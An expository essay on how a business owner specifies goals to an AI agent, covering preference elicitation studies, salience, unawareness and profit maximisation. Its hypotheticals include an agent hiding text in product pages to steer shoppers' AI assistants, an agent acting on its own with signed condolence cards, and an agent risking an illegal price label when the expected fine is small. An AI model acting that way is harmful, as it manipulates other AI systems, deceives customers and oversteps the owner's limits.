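
The warning made the largest difference. Without it, four out of five students thought their list was complete or saw no reason to continue. Students with higher targets found more objectives, but those who had to find nine found about five on average. Headings added little once students had read the warning. Students who had already chosen an internship did no better than those who were still choosing, so recent experience of the decision did not seem to help.

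Bond and colleagues recommend asking people to roughly double the length of their first list before showing them a ready-made one. In a group, they recommend that each member write a list alone before any discussion, because people tend to drop their own ideas and follow those they hear. For the shop, the founder, the finance director and the heads of buying and customer service would each write a list and double it before comparing them. Asking "anything else?" at the end of a form would probably add very little to any of their lists.

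### Stating a preference and showing it

Even with a complete list of objectives, the agent would not know how to trade them off against each other. The founder could describe the trade-offs in words, or she could show the agent her past decisions. Economists call what a person says she wants her stated preference, and what her choices imply her revealed preference. In principle, a written statement can be as precise as its author can make it, while a limited number of choices is usually consistent with many different preferences. Suppose the founder once refunded a $60 casserole dish after the deadline and refused a late claim on a $200 mixer. She may have looked at the price, the customer's history or the reason for the return, and the agent cannot tell which from these two decisions alone.

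The lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang compared written instructions with earlier choices as a basis for predicting a subject's new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 65% of the new choices correctly with no information about the subject, 71% with written instructions and 74% with earlier choices. Over 13 decisions, that is about 8.5, 9.2 and 9.6 correct predictions. The instructions therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement that the earlier choices did. Ellis and Huang left out six subjects whose instructions were completely uninformative, which probably makes written instructions look slightly better than they would be in ordinary use.

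When the model saw only two of a subject's earlier choices, it did as well as it had with the written instructions, provided that the choices were difficult. With two easy choices, where one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payment, it reached only 68%. This makes sense because most people decide easy cases the same way. Likewise, the founder would tell her agent more by showing it how she handled a borderline claim from a loyal customer than by showing it that she refunds pans that arrive broken.

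The share of correct predictions rose to 73% when Claude's description of each subject's preferences replaced the subject's own instructions, so Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the subjects' writing. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' instructions. They used words such as "expected" and "value" far more often, whereas the subjects wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning. However, Claude wrote each description from the subject's 13 choices. The result shows that a text can hold nearly all the useful information in those choices, but not that an AI could have written it without them. Results also depended on which model wrote the descriptions, as GPT-5.4 predicted 71% of choices correctly from its own descriptions and 74% from Claude's.

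Subjects also differed widely from one another. Choices were the better guide for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Ellis and Huang found that the advantage of choices was greatest among subjects who departed from expected utility theory in ways that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Such a person might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so the theory requires the same preference in both. About a quarter of subjects never departed from the theory in these ways, and they showed no significant gap between choices and instructions. With each additional departure, the match rate fell by 4.1 percentage points for instructions and by 2.6 for choices.

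Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have preferences with more dimensions, which are harder to describe but still affect every choice they make. If so, the gap might be wider in a business, where preferences have many more dimensions than in any lottery. Ellis and Huang cite Liang and Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, for the concern that people may find it harder to state their preferences precisely as a decision gains dimensions. Shahidi and colleagues, economists who study markets in which AI agents trade for people, also expect such agents to make elicitation easier. Both could be true, since easier elicitation does not help with inputs that nobody thinks to ask about.

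This small gap is a poor guide for firms, especially because preferences over lotteries are so simple. Ellis and Huang fitted a standard formula that uses one number for each person's attitude to risk and allows for errors. It predicted 75% of the new choices, about as many as Claude did. No single number could summarise what the founder wants from her shop. The subjects also saw every prize and probability on the screen, along with summary figures such as the average payment, so they could not forget an input as the MBA students did.

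In a business, either written instructions or past decisions could be the better guide to what the founder wants. Written instructions will omit more, but past decisions also become harder to interpret as the number of inputs grows, and they can't show the effect of an input that never varied. The founder's records may also mislead. If she refused most late refund requests in January because the shop was short of cash, an agent that learns from that month's records will conclude that she is strict.

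She could give the agent both her records and her instructions, but it would have to decide which to follow when they disagree. For Claude and for GPT-5.4, the two sources led to different predictions in roughly a quarter of cases. When Ellis and Huang supplied both, Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A firm that switches models could therefore change its agent's behaviour without changing its instructions.

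### Instructing an agent when the goal is known

In the cases described so far, people had to work out what they wanted before they could say it. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra removed that step by giving every participant the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry, once as the buyer and once as the seller. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created $4,000 for the two sides to divide. At a price of $19,500, for example, the seller gained $1,500 and the buyer $2,500. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything. Participants received a bonus that rose with their agents' average gain. They saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting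 their instructions.

When AI agents negotiated for people, the results varied considerably more than the randomness in a language model's output would explain, so the agents did not make people's differences irrelevant. Imas and colleagues report that the spread of outcomes was at least as large as when people negotiated with each other directly in the same setting. Participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 16.9% of the variation even though the agents had no access to them. Embeddings (numerical summaries of text, here presumably of the instructions) explained 63%. Using better models made little difference.

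Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent so that it effectively serves one's goal, and suggest that it could become a new source of economic inequality. Their experiment is good evidence that people with identical goals get different results from the same AI, but it is less clear that the difference reflects skill at communicating with machines. Participants had to write a "strategic playbook" for the agent, so someone who understood the goal perfectly but was a poor negotiator would probably have written poor instructions and done badly with a human agent too. The founder can avoid part of this problem by telling her agent what she wants from a supplier and letting it choose the tactics.

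The researchers also introduce the term specification hazard. They argue that an instruction to an AI agent is an incomplete contract, like an agreement with an employee, but that the principal has fewer ways to make up for the gaps. A firm that cannot describe everything a salesperson should do can pay a commission, because it knows that salespeople want money. A language model doesn't work for pay, and its principal cannot inspect the objective that training has given it. Results therefore depend less on how the firm structures incentives and more on whether the model's objective, once the instruction has shaped it, matches the firm's own. This seems to describe the founder's position correctly, although she, unlike most employers, can run the same agent on invented cases before it makes any real decisions, as the participants did with their trial negotiations.

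### Whether people notice a poor match

Testing helps only if the founder can tell a good result from a bad one. Ellis and Huang asked their subjects to choose between an agent that had seen their choices and one that had read their instructions. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that later predicted them better, which is not reliably different from chance. Subjects who picked the agent with their instructions believed on average that it was more accurate, but it was less accurate. Those who picked the other agent were right on average that it was more accurate, but they greatly overestimated its lead. The two agents differed on average by less than half a decision in 13, so the difference was very hard to notice and choosing the worse agent did them little harm.

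People may also miss larger differences. In Anthropic's Project Deal trial, Claude agents bought and sold goods for participants in four versions of a marketplace run at the same time. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the people with the weaker agents got worse deals and did not notice. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 participants played three bargaining games, with an AI that advised them in one, coached them in another and acted for them in the third. Their preferences among the three forms of help did not match how well they did with each.

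In all three cases, people could not easily see what a different agent, or a different kind of help, would have achieved for them. The founder will have the same difficulty with some decisions but not others. She can read a refund refusal and judge whether she agrees, but if her agent negotiates a 4% discount from a supplier, she can't tell from the result that better instructions would have got 7%.

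## Inputs that matter only once they are noticed

A checklist can remind the founder only of objectives that its author thought to include. She also has dormant inputs, which nothing has yet brought to her attention. When something does, she may react strongly, and researchers disagree about how to interpret such reactions. She may have discovered a concern she had all along, given too much weight to something minor because it surprised her, or had no preference until that moment. The interpretation matters because she has to decide whether to write her reaction into the agent's instructions.

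### Four ways an input can lie dormant

The founder may have forgotten the input. Years ago she stopped buying from a factory after a fire there injured several workers. The agent has no record of this, so when it finds that the factory now sells the cheapest saucepans, it places an order. When the founder sees the invoice, she remembers the fire and cancels the order.

In other cases, the input has always stayed at an acceptable level. The shop's courier has always collected parcels at five in the afternoon. The agent finds another that charges $300 a week less but comes at three in the morning, and its lorry wakes eight households behind the warehouse. The founder has always known that her neighbours sleep at night, but none of her past decisions affected their sleep, so she has never weighed it against money. Fair pricing in an emergency went unconsidered for the same reason.

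Sometimes nobody has thought of the input. Suppose many customers now use AI assistants to compare pans, and the agent discovers that it can win orders by hiding text in the product pages for those assistants to read. Nobody had thought of this trick when the founder opened the shop, so no interviewer could have asked her about it.

Sometimes no preference exists until the situation arises. The agent starts sending condolence cards, signed with the founder's name, to customers who mention a death in the family when they return an order. The founder reads one and doesn't know what she thinks. By evening she has decided the cards are wrong, but she might have decided the opposite if she had first seen a grateful reply from a customer.

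A reminder would have been enough to bring the fire to mind. Someone would have had to ask what would happen if the collection time changed to find out about the neighbours, and a business has thousands of details like this that normally stay the same. No question could have revealed the founder's view of hidden text before anyone had thought of the trick. Asking early about the condolence cards would have produced an answer, but it might have depended on how the question was worded.

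### Why past choices are silent about constants

An agent that learns from the founder's past decisions cannot learn from them how much she cares about her neighbours' sleep. Suppose she judges a courier by

U = −c − wn

where c is the weekly cost in dollars, n is the number of households the courier wakes, and w is what she would pay each week to let one household sleep. In all her past decisions n was 0, so U was −c whatever the value of w. If w is $0, the night courier is better for her by $300 a week. If w is $100, it is worse by $500. Both values fit her records perfectly.

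More records would not help. Let z be any input that has always been at the level z₀, and let x stand for all the others. For any function g(x, z) that equals zero whenever z = z₀, U and U + g rank every option in the founder's records in the same order, so the records cannot distinguish them. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule keeps exactly the beliefs about w that it got from its designer or its training. A program that favours simple formulas will probably leave w at zero. A language model will guess from what people generally think about lorries at three in the morning, and will probably guess well.

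The exception is an input that never varied because the founder chose to keep it constant. Suppose night couriers had offered her the same $300 saving every year and she had always turned them down. Her records would still show n = 0 throughout, but anyone who knew about the offers could infer that eight households' sleep was worth more than $300 to her, so w was above $37.50. Firms usually record what they did but seldom what they declined, so an agent will often be unable to tell whether an input stayed constant by choice or because the question never came up.

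### How attention changes the weights

Salience is the degree to which an input stands out in a particular situation. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, give an exact account of how it affects decisions. In their basic model a shopper compares goods that have a quality q and a price p, both measured in dollars. Without any distortion, a good is worth q − p to her. An attribute is salient when it is far from its average level among the goods on offer. One measure of this is the salience function

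σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

where a is the good's level of the attribute and ā is the average. Salience rises as a moves away from the average, but a given gap counts for less when both numbers are large. A difference of $10 stands out between prices of $10 and $20 and hardly at all between $50 and $60.

The shopper then overweights whichever attribute is more salient. If that is quality, she values the good at

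2q/(1 + δ) − 2δp/(1 + δ)

and if it is price, the two weights change places. The number δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 there is no distortion, and as δ approaches 0 she ignores the less salient attribute altogether.

Bordalo and colleagues illustrate this with two wines. A shopper thinks a French syrah is worth $30 and an Australian shiraz $20. A wine store charges $20 for the syrah and $10 for the shiraz, while a restaurant charges $60 and $50. The French wine is worth $10 more to the shopper and costs $10 more in both places, so an undistorted shopper would be indifferent. The table shows what happens if δ is 0.5.

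| | Quality | Price | Salience of quality | Salience of price | Undistorted value | Distorted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store, French | 30 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 10 | −6.7 |
| Store, Australian | 20 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 10 | 0 |
| Restaurant, French | 30 | 60 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −30 | 0 |
| Restaurant, Australian | 20 | 50 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −30 | −6.7 |

She buys the Australian wine in the store, where price is salient, and the French wine in the restaurant, where quality is.

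An attribute at its average level has a salience of zero, roughly like a dormant input. Bordalo and colleagues later add what a person expects to the comparison, alongside what is on offer, and this version fits the founder better. For simplicity, let ā be what she expects. She expects a courier to wake nobody, so when the night courier wakes eight households, the salience is 8/8 = 1, the highest possible. The saving stands out much less, because a bill of $700 when she expected $1,000 has a salience of only 300/1,700, or 0.18. With δ = 0.5, the weight on sleep doubles relative to the weight on cost. If w is really $25, waking the neighbours does $200 of harm by her own standards, which is less than the $300 saving, but she treats it as $400 and cancels the courier. If w is $100, she cancels with or without the distortion, so salience changes her decision only when the undistorted harm and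 the saving are fairly close.

Other options on the list can have a similar effect. Suppose the wine store adds a third bottle, also worth $30 to the shopper but priced at $30. She would never buy it, but it raises the average price to $20, exactly the price of the French wine. The French wine's price now has no salience, so she switches to it from the Australian wine. Bordalo and colleagues cite a survey by Timothy Heath and Subimal Chatterjee that found such decoys usually help the better, more expensive product and seldom the cheaper one, as the model predicts. Other economists have suggested that decoys work by giving shoppers information about quality, which would not be a distortion. If the founder's agent shows her three suppliers, one of them badly overpriced, she may choose a more expensive one than she otherwise would. An agent that learns from this choice will then overestimate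 how much she will pay for quality.

Bordalo and colleagues' theory also covers older findings. For example, people are more willing to travel ten minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator than on a $125 jacket. These findings are good evidence that context changes how much weight people give to attributes they already know about. They are less informative about attributes a person has never considered, because Bordalo and colleagues assume that the shopper knows every quality and price from the start.

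### Why unawareness differs from low probability

If the founder thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the warehouse will flood this year, she can buy insurance, tell the agent what to do in a flood, and raise her estimate after heavy rain. She could do none of this about hidden text in product pages before anyone had thought of it. She had not assigned it any probability, not even zero, since assigning zero would mean she had considered it and ruled it out. Under Bayes' rule, she could also never revise a probability of zero, because the rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero.

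Economists call a person unaware of a possibility if she does not have it in mind at all. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) models how such a person's beliefs change when she becomes aware of something. In the model, a state of the world assigns one of the consequences she knows to each action she knows. If the founder can buy from either of two suppliers, and the pans will either sell or sit in the warehouse, there are 2² = 4 states. If she then learns of a third consequence, that the authorities may recall pans because their coating is unsafe, there are 3² = 9. If she had instead discovered a third supplier, there would be 2³ = 8, because each old state would split in two according to whether that supplier's pans sold.

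Karni and Vierø show that, under their axioms, adding new states reduces the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion. Suppose the founder gave her four original states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and after hearing about recalls she gives the five new states 0.2 in total. The original four become 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08, so the first is still four times as likely as the last. This is called reverse Bayesianism because she adds states and scales down the old ones, whereas in ordinary Bayesian updating a person rules out states and scales up the rest.

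She also ranks the old consequences, and lotteries over them, exactly as before, and her utility function gains a value for the recall. If people behave like this, a firm that discovers a dormant input can keep everything it has already told its agent and add to it. The theory doesn't determine what the new value should be, or how much probability the new states should get.

How well the theory fits the founder's case depends on what she meant by her description of the night courier before the discovery. She thought of it as "the same service for $300 less" and preferred it. Now she prefers the day courier. If she meant a service that disturbs nobody, she has not changed her ranking of the old outcomes, because "cheaper, but wakes eight households" is a new outcome. If her description left the neighbours out, it covered both quiet and noisy collections, and the discovery has reversed a ranking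 that should stay fixed under the theory. An agent that has stored only the old description cannot tell which she meant.

The proportional rule can fail too. If the founder learns that the cheap courier disturbs people, she might also doubt its punctuality, which would change the relative likelihood of states she already knew about. Karni later worked with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) on a more general version in which a discovery can also rule out states the person once thought possible.

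People often expect surprises without knowing what they will be. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend the theory to someone who has beliefs about how likely she is to discover unknown consequences and assigns a utility to them even though she cannot describe them. A founder who expects such surprises to be unpleasant could reasonably accept a little less profit to keep her agent to familiar methods.

A person may also know that something exists without knowing what it consists of. Halpern and Piermont (2018), in *Partial Awareness*, describe a buyer who has heard of quantum computers but is unaware of the property that sets them apart from ordinary ones. If she were only uncertain whether a machine had the property, she could write a contract that made the sale conditional on it. Because she is unaware of the property, she cannot write that clause, but she can agree to pay only if the machine is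 a quantum computer. In one example, she also suspects that the term might instead mean a machine that lacks a second property, which she does know about. She therefore demands a quantum computer that has the second property, and gets the machine she wants.

The founder can similarly tell her agent to buy only food-grade pans that also withstand ordinary cooking heat, even if she doesn't know which tests make a pan "food-grade". A written instruction has an advantage over a reward formula here, because a language model may interpret the term more accurately than she could. But it may also interpret the term in a way she would not accept, and she can't check for this if she doesn't know the definition. Halpern and Piermont also assume that a buyer's values for different objects add up, with no interactions between them. Naming a concept would not have helped against hidden text in product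 pages, because the founder did not yet have a name for it.

### What it costs to think ahead

The founder could have foreseen the problem with the courier if she had thought for long enough. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) studies people who are "unaware, but aware that they are unaware". They know that something may go wrong with an agreement, and they can find out what by thinking, but thinking takes time and effort. In Tirole's example, anyone can foresee a rise in the price of oil, but the parties to a contract may not think of it and so fail to link their price to the price of oil.

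In Tirole's model, a buyer and a seller know of one design, which is right for the buyer with probability 1 − ρ. Otherwise some other design is right, and the parties can switch to it later at an adjustment cost a. The more the buyer thinks before signing, the more likely he is to discover the right design if it is not the familiar one, though he can never be certain of discovering it. Because an early discovery saves only the adjustment cost, the two parties together should never spend more than ρa on thinking. If a new courier contract has a 10% chance of being wrong for the shop, and fixing it later would cost $500, then thinking about it in advance is worth at most $50, or half an hour if the founder values her time at $100 an hour. Some inputs are therefore dormant because someone sensibly decided to stop thinking.

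The buyer may still think for too long, because if he asks for a change later, the seller can demand a share of what the change is worth. Say the wrong design costs the buyer $2,500 and the adjustment $500, and the seller takes half of the $2,000 gained by switching. The buyer then loses $1,500, which gives him a reason to spend up to $150 on thinking, where $50 would be the limit for the two of them together. A seller who foresees this may offer a lower price at the start, which weakens the buyer's incentive without changing what the thinking is worth. Tirole concludes that contracts can be too complete as well as too incomplete. An AI agent does not bargain with the founder for a share, but the company that supplies it might. *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design* (Pavan and Tirole, 2022) uses a related model to explain why laws that force disclosure can be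 desirable. A supplier that has seen its agents sign thousands of courier contracts could warn all its customers about night collections for far less than it would cost each of them to think of the problem.

Delegation can also raise the cost of a mistake. A person can usually correct a mistake in one contract, but an agent may repeat it across two thousand products before anyone notices. If each correction costs $5, the total adjustment cost is $10,000, and with the same 10% chance of an error, it is worth spending up to $1,000 on thinking beforehand. Half an hour was enough for a single contract, but the founder should probably spend a day or more on her instructions to the agent.

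### Judgment as the work of finding out what an action is worth

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) separate two kinds of knowledge that a decision needs. Prediction provides information about the state of the world. They use "judgment" to mean the effort of working out what an action would be worth in a given state. A bank, for example, can predict how likely a card payment is to be fraudulent. Unless the prediction is certain, the bank must also know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with approving a fraud, and a better fraud detector does not help it make that comparison.

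The basic model has two possible states and two actions. The safe action is worth S in either state. The risky action is worth either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less. The decision maker doesn't know which it is worth in a given state until she has applied judgment to that state. Before then, she believes it is worth R with probability v.

Suppose a sudden rush of orders for stockpots has one of two equally likely causes. Either a television cook has praised the shop's stockpot, or a town has to boil its water. Leaving the price alone is the safe action and is worth 100. Raising it is risky and is worth 180 with probability v = 0.4, or 0 otherwise. If the founder knows nothing more, raising the price is worth 0.4 × 180 = 72 on average, so she leaves it alone. Now suppose she gets an AI that identifies the cause perfectly, but she still has no judgment about what raising the price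 is worth in either case. Raising it is still worth 72 on average whichever cause the AI identifies, so she still leaves the price alone and the prediction is worth nothing.

If judgment took no effort and she had no prediction, she would work out in advance whether raising the price is right in each of the two cases. She would raise it only if that was right in both, because if it was right in just one, raising it would be worth 90 on average, less than the 100 she gets by not raising it. The probability that it is right in both is 0.16, so her expected payoff is 0.16 × 180 + 0.84 × 100 = 112.8. With both prediction and judgment, her expected payoff is 0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 100 = 132.

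Judgment takes time, however. Agrawal and colleagues assume that in each period she reaches an answer with probability λ and otherwise has to wait for the next. With a discount factor γ, this multiplies the expected payoff by

λ / (1 − (1 − λ)γ)

If γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, the 132 falls to 120, which is still better than the safe action. If λ is instead 0.2, it falls to 94, and she does better by leaving the price alone without thinking about it.

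When there are many states, the decision maker needs a separate judgment for each one in which the best action might differ. Agrawal and colleagues suppose that an AI can identify some states and not others. In the states it cannot identify, judgment isn't worth the effort and the decision maker takes the safe action. As the AI learns to identify more states, better judgment becomes more valuable. They speculate that machines will handle the most common states, because people already know what to do in them, and the rarest ones, because a fixed default is the best anyone can do there. People would apply judgment to the states in between.

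This helps to explain why delegating to AI exposes dormant inputs. Without the agent, the founder could not have spotted a water emergency in one town quickly enough to change the price of kettles there. The agent can recognise the emergency within an hour, so she now has to decide whether it should affect the price, which she never had to do before.

Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people can supply judgment, since in 2019 they saw no way for an AI to infer a person's utility function. That assumption now looks too strong as a general rule, because the language models in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment learned something about people's preferences from their earlier choices. But the prizes and probabilities in those lotteries varied throughout. The assumption is more plausible for an input that has never varied, where the agent can draw only on other people's preferences.

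### Discovery, distortion or construction

In the judgment model, raising the price in an emergency is already worth either R or r to the founder before she thinks about it, and thinking reveals which. This may not be true of dormant inputs. When she cancels the night courier after an angry visit from a neighbour, she may be acting on a weight that was there all along, an inflated one, or one that formed during the visit.

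The wine examples strongly suggest distortion. The shopper changes her choice between the store and the restaurant, although the only difference she cares about is a $40 charge that she pays on either bottle. That change could be defended on the grounds that people want different things in restaurants, but switching bottles because of a third that she would never buy is harder to defend. By the same reasoning, the neighbour's visit gave the founder a vivid picture of the harm but no comparable picture of the $300.

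But anyone who calls a weight distorted needs an undistorted one to compare it with. Bordalo and colleagues have one for wine because they assume the shopper already knows what each bottle is worth to her. The founder has no such figure for her neighbours' sleep. She gave it no weight while it was out of mind, and she has thought about it only when something had just drawn her attention to it. In their model, neglect is also a distortion, since the less salient attribute loses the weight that the salient one gains. If the founder thinks too much about the neighbours after the visit, she probably thought too little about them when she typed "increase profit".

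In Karni and Vierø's model of unawareness, by contrast, a person who makes a discovery knows everything she knew before and one thing more, so there is no reason to prefer her earlier view. One of their examples is the arrival of syphilis in Europe after the voyages to the New World. Europeans who became more cautious about sex were responding to a consequence they could not have taken into account before, rather than letting a salient disease distract them from their true preferences. The founder's objection to hidden text seems to be of this kind. Yet the model does not allow for her to overreact, because it treats whatever utility she assigns to a new consequence as correct from the start. It describes how a consistent person would respond to a discovery but offers little evidence that people are that consistent.

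Both accounts assume that there is a true weight. Many psychologists doubt this. Slovic's *The construction of preference* (1995) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering a question about them, and that equivalent ways of asking lead to systematically different answers. In the best-known experiments, which he began with Sarah Lichtenstein, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, and then put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if two procedures rank the same options differently. Baruch Fischhoff, another psychologist, also studied cases in which people may have no preference until a task requires one.

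The founder could easily do the same. She might keep the night courier when asked to choose between the two, but say $400 when asked for the smallest weekly saving that would make up for waking the neighbours, which means $300 is not enough. The two answers would give an agent opposite instructions. If she has no preference beyond what the questions produce, a longer interview will not settle the matter.

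The evidence for construction is strongest where the options are close, as the two bets usually were. Rewording a question is unlikely to make her willing to buy from the factory that had the fire. It is more likely to change her answer about the condolence cards, since she has few settled views that bear on them, and those conflict.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

The most direct test is to wait and ask again. Suppose that on the day of the neighbour's visit the founder would give up $400 a week to stop the night collections, but three months later she would give up only $160. At $160 she should keep the courier, because it saves $300. Salience theory predicts a fall like this, because she has grown used to the collections and they no longer contrast with what she expects. If she had made a genuine discovery, the figure should stay near $400. If she constructs an answer each time,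 it should depend more on the wording of the question than on the date.

The fall could also have happened because she forgot the neighbours again, or because the agent now answers their complaints without telling her. In either case, she may still care about the harm even though she has stopped noticing it. A fair test would therefore give her the same facts again, calmly and alongside the saving, before asking for a figure. It would also check whether the facts had changed, since she ought to care less if the neighbours have put in thicker windows.

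The founder could also vary the number of households. With the salience function above, a courier that wakes one household stands out exactly as much as one that wakes fifty, because she expected none. Real concern for the neighbours should grow with the number of people affected. If she would give up about the same amount in either case, her figure probably reflects her shock at the news more than the harm. To test whether she is constructing her answer, someone can ask her the question in two equivalent ways, some weeks apart.

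In the study by Bond and colleagues, doctoral students who added objectives to their lists still rated the additions highly a week later, which is slight evidence of discovery. But a week is short, and the students didn't have to give anything up to rate an objective highly. We would need to see managers give up money for a newly noticed input and still do so months later.

Until someone collects such evidence, the founder should probably treat her first reaction as better evidence that an input matters than of how much it matters. Bordalo and colleagues and Karni and Vierø would agree that the neighbours' sleep belongs in her utility function. Their theories differ mainly over the weight she gives it on the day of the visit. She can reasonably stop the night collections that afternoon and wait a few months before giving the agent a figure for w.

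## Whether profit can stand in for everything a firm wants

The founder would not need to put a figure on her neighbours' sleep if she could safely instruct her agent to consider only profit. Many economists would say she can. Her accounts already record profit in dollars, and her agent can use it to compare any two options without asking her. Many of the concerns she forgot to list also eventually affect profit. Under certain conditions, all the owners of a firm should want it to pursue the same financial goal, however much their tastes differ.

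### Why owners with different tastes could agree

Suppose the founder and the finance director each own half of the shop. The founder wants to spend her money this year, while the finance director is saving for next year. The shop can follow either of two plans, and both owners can borrow or save as much as they like at 10% interest.

| For each owner | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Payment this year | $60,000 | $20,000 |
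| Payment next year | $44,000 | $99,000 |
| Most the founder can spend this year | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Most the finance director can spend next year | $110,000 | $121,000 |

Both owners are better off with plan B, which has the higher present value. Plan A pays earlier, which seems to suit the founder, but under plan B she can borrow $90,000 against next year's payment and have $110,000 to spend now. The choice therefore doesn't depend on when either owner wants the money. Economists call this a separation result, because it separates the firm's decision from its owners' tastes. Vravosinos notes in *Corporate control under common ownership* that profit maximisation has been the standard assumption about firms at least since Irving Fisher's separation theorem of 1930.

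The result extends to risk if markets are complete, meaning that for any state of the world, people can buy or sell a claim that pays a dollar only in that state. Every plan then has a market value, found by multiplying its payment in each state by the price of that state's claim and adding the results. An owner who dislikes the risks of the most valuable plan can sell them and keep the extra value.

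Markets must also be competitive, so that the firm's choice does not affect prices. Otherwise, a General Motors shareholder who also buys its cars may prefer lower prices to higher profits, as Hart and Zingales (2017) point out in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. If markets are both complete and competitive, the owners will unanimously want maximum profit, according to Hart's *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies* (1979).

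In a 1970 article for the *New York Times Magazine*, the economist Milton Friedman argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and should run the business as they desire. He said this will generally mean making as much money as possible within the rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". Owners who care about charity can give away their own profits. Profit matters in this argument because owners usually want it, and an agent that follows Friedman still has to know what ethical custom requires.

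Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argues that nobody can maximise in more than one dimension, so purposeful behaviour requires a single-valued objective. If the founder tells her agent to maximise both profit and customer satisfaction, the agent has no way to choose between a lenient refund policy that pleases more customers and a strict one that earns $3,000 more. Jensen is right about this, but his argument does not show that the single value must be money. The founder's utility function is also single-valued, however many inputs and interactions it contains, though profit has the advantage that people have already worked out how to measure it.

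### Plans that have no market price

Real markets are far from complete. For example, the founder can't buy a contract that pays out if a television cook praises a rival's stockpot. In *Shareholder Unanimity*, Zierhut and Hara (2025) survey fifty years of research on firms in incomplete markets and conclude that profit maximisation is not well defined in such markets. To compare two plans, a manager needs the market value of what each would produce, and the output of an untried plan may have no such value.

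Say that the shop will earn $50,000 next year whether or not the government puts a tariff on imported pans. A new plan would earn $80,000 without the tariff and $30,000 with it. The only thing the owners can trade is a savings account that, for simplicity, pays no interest. A certain dollar next year is therefore worth a dollar today, but no market price shows how to divide that dollar between the two states. If a dollar payable only without the tariff is worth p, the new plan is worth

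80,000p + 30,000(1 − p) = 30,000 + 50,000p

which is more than $50,000 only if p is above 0.4. The founder's husband works at the port and could lose his job if there is a tariff, so she values money most in that case, and her p is 0.3. The finance director's wife works for a domestic pan factory that the tariff would help, so his p is 0.6. The new plan is worth $45,000 to the founder and $60,000 to him. They agree on the value of the present plan, and both want "profit", but they disagree about which plan yields more of it.

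Zierhut and Hara describe a rule for choosing in such cases, which the economist Jacques Drèze proposed in 1974. The firm averages its owners' valuations, weighted by their shares. If the founder now owns 60% of the shop and the finance director 40%, the average is $51,000, so the shop should adopt the new plan. The founder loses $3,000 by her own valuation and the finance director gains $4,000 by his, so he can pay her enough to make both better off. This treats their valuations as fixed, which is reasonable only for fairly small changes. But the firm has to ask each owner what money is worth to them in each state, and profit was attractive mainly because it avoided such questions.

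Owners do agree under some conditions. If traded assets, including the firm's own shares, can reproduce the payments of every plan the firm could choose, then every plan has a market price, and owners who take prices as given want the most valuable one. Hart proves that even without this condition, shareholders will want the firm to maximise the net market value of its shares if each firm is negligible relative to the whole economy. This result matters because real markets never cover every risk. The manager must still estimate how much an untried plan would be worth.

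### What the agent must still decide

Even if both owners accept profit as the goal, the agent must make further choices to calculate it, such as how to compare profit in different years. A new packing system costs $30,000 now and saves $10,000 at the end of each of the next four years. At an interest rate of 5%, the savings are worth about $35,500 today, so the system is a good investment. At 15%, they are worth about $28,500, so it is a bad one. The founder earns 5% on her savings, but her bank charges 15% on loans. Whether the system increases profit therefore depends on whether she pays for it from savings or with a loan. The two owners in the separation example avoided this problem only because they could borrow and save at the same rate.

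The agent also needs to know how much risk to take. Before Christmas it could order a container of air fryers, with an even chance of earning $200,000 or losing $150,000, which is an average gain of $25,000. Someone with small stakes in hundreds of unrelated firms should want all of them to take such gambles, since the gains and losses would largely cancel out. But the founder has most of her wealth in one shop, and a loss of $150,000 might close it.

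An agent that treats the law as a cost will risk breaking it when the expected fine is smaller than the gain. For example, a label reading "was $80" would raise sales of a saucepan by $4,000, but the pan was at that price for only two weeks, and the agent estimates a 5% chance of a $20,000 fine. The expected fine is $1,000, so the agent will print the label. Friedman meant the law as a limit on moneymaking, which would forbid the label if it is illegal. The agent would still have to decide whether two weeks was long enough to make the label legal, and how cautious to be when it can't tell.

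The goal of maximising profit can support opposite decisions, because reputation affects profit slowly and by an unknown amount. Hart and Zingales discuss Turing, a drug company that raised the price of its medicine Daraprim fifty-fold. Its chief executive at the time, Martin Shkreli, said that he had a legal duty to maximise the shareholders' financial return. Hart and Zingales reply that he could have refused to raise the price because the damage to Turing's reputation would be disastrous, as it turned out to be. The founder's agent faces a smaller version of this choice when it decides whether to double the price of kettles while a town has to boil its water. It can measure the extra revenue within a day, but may have no records for estimating how many customers the shop would lose.

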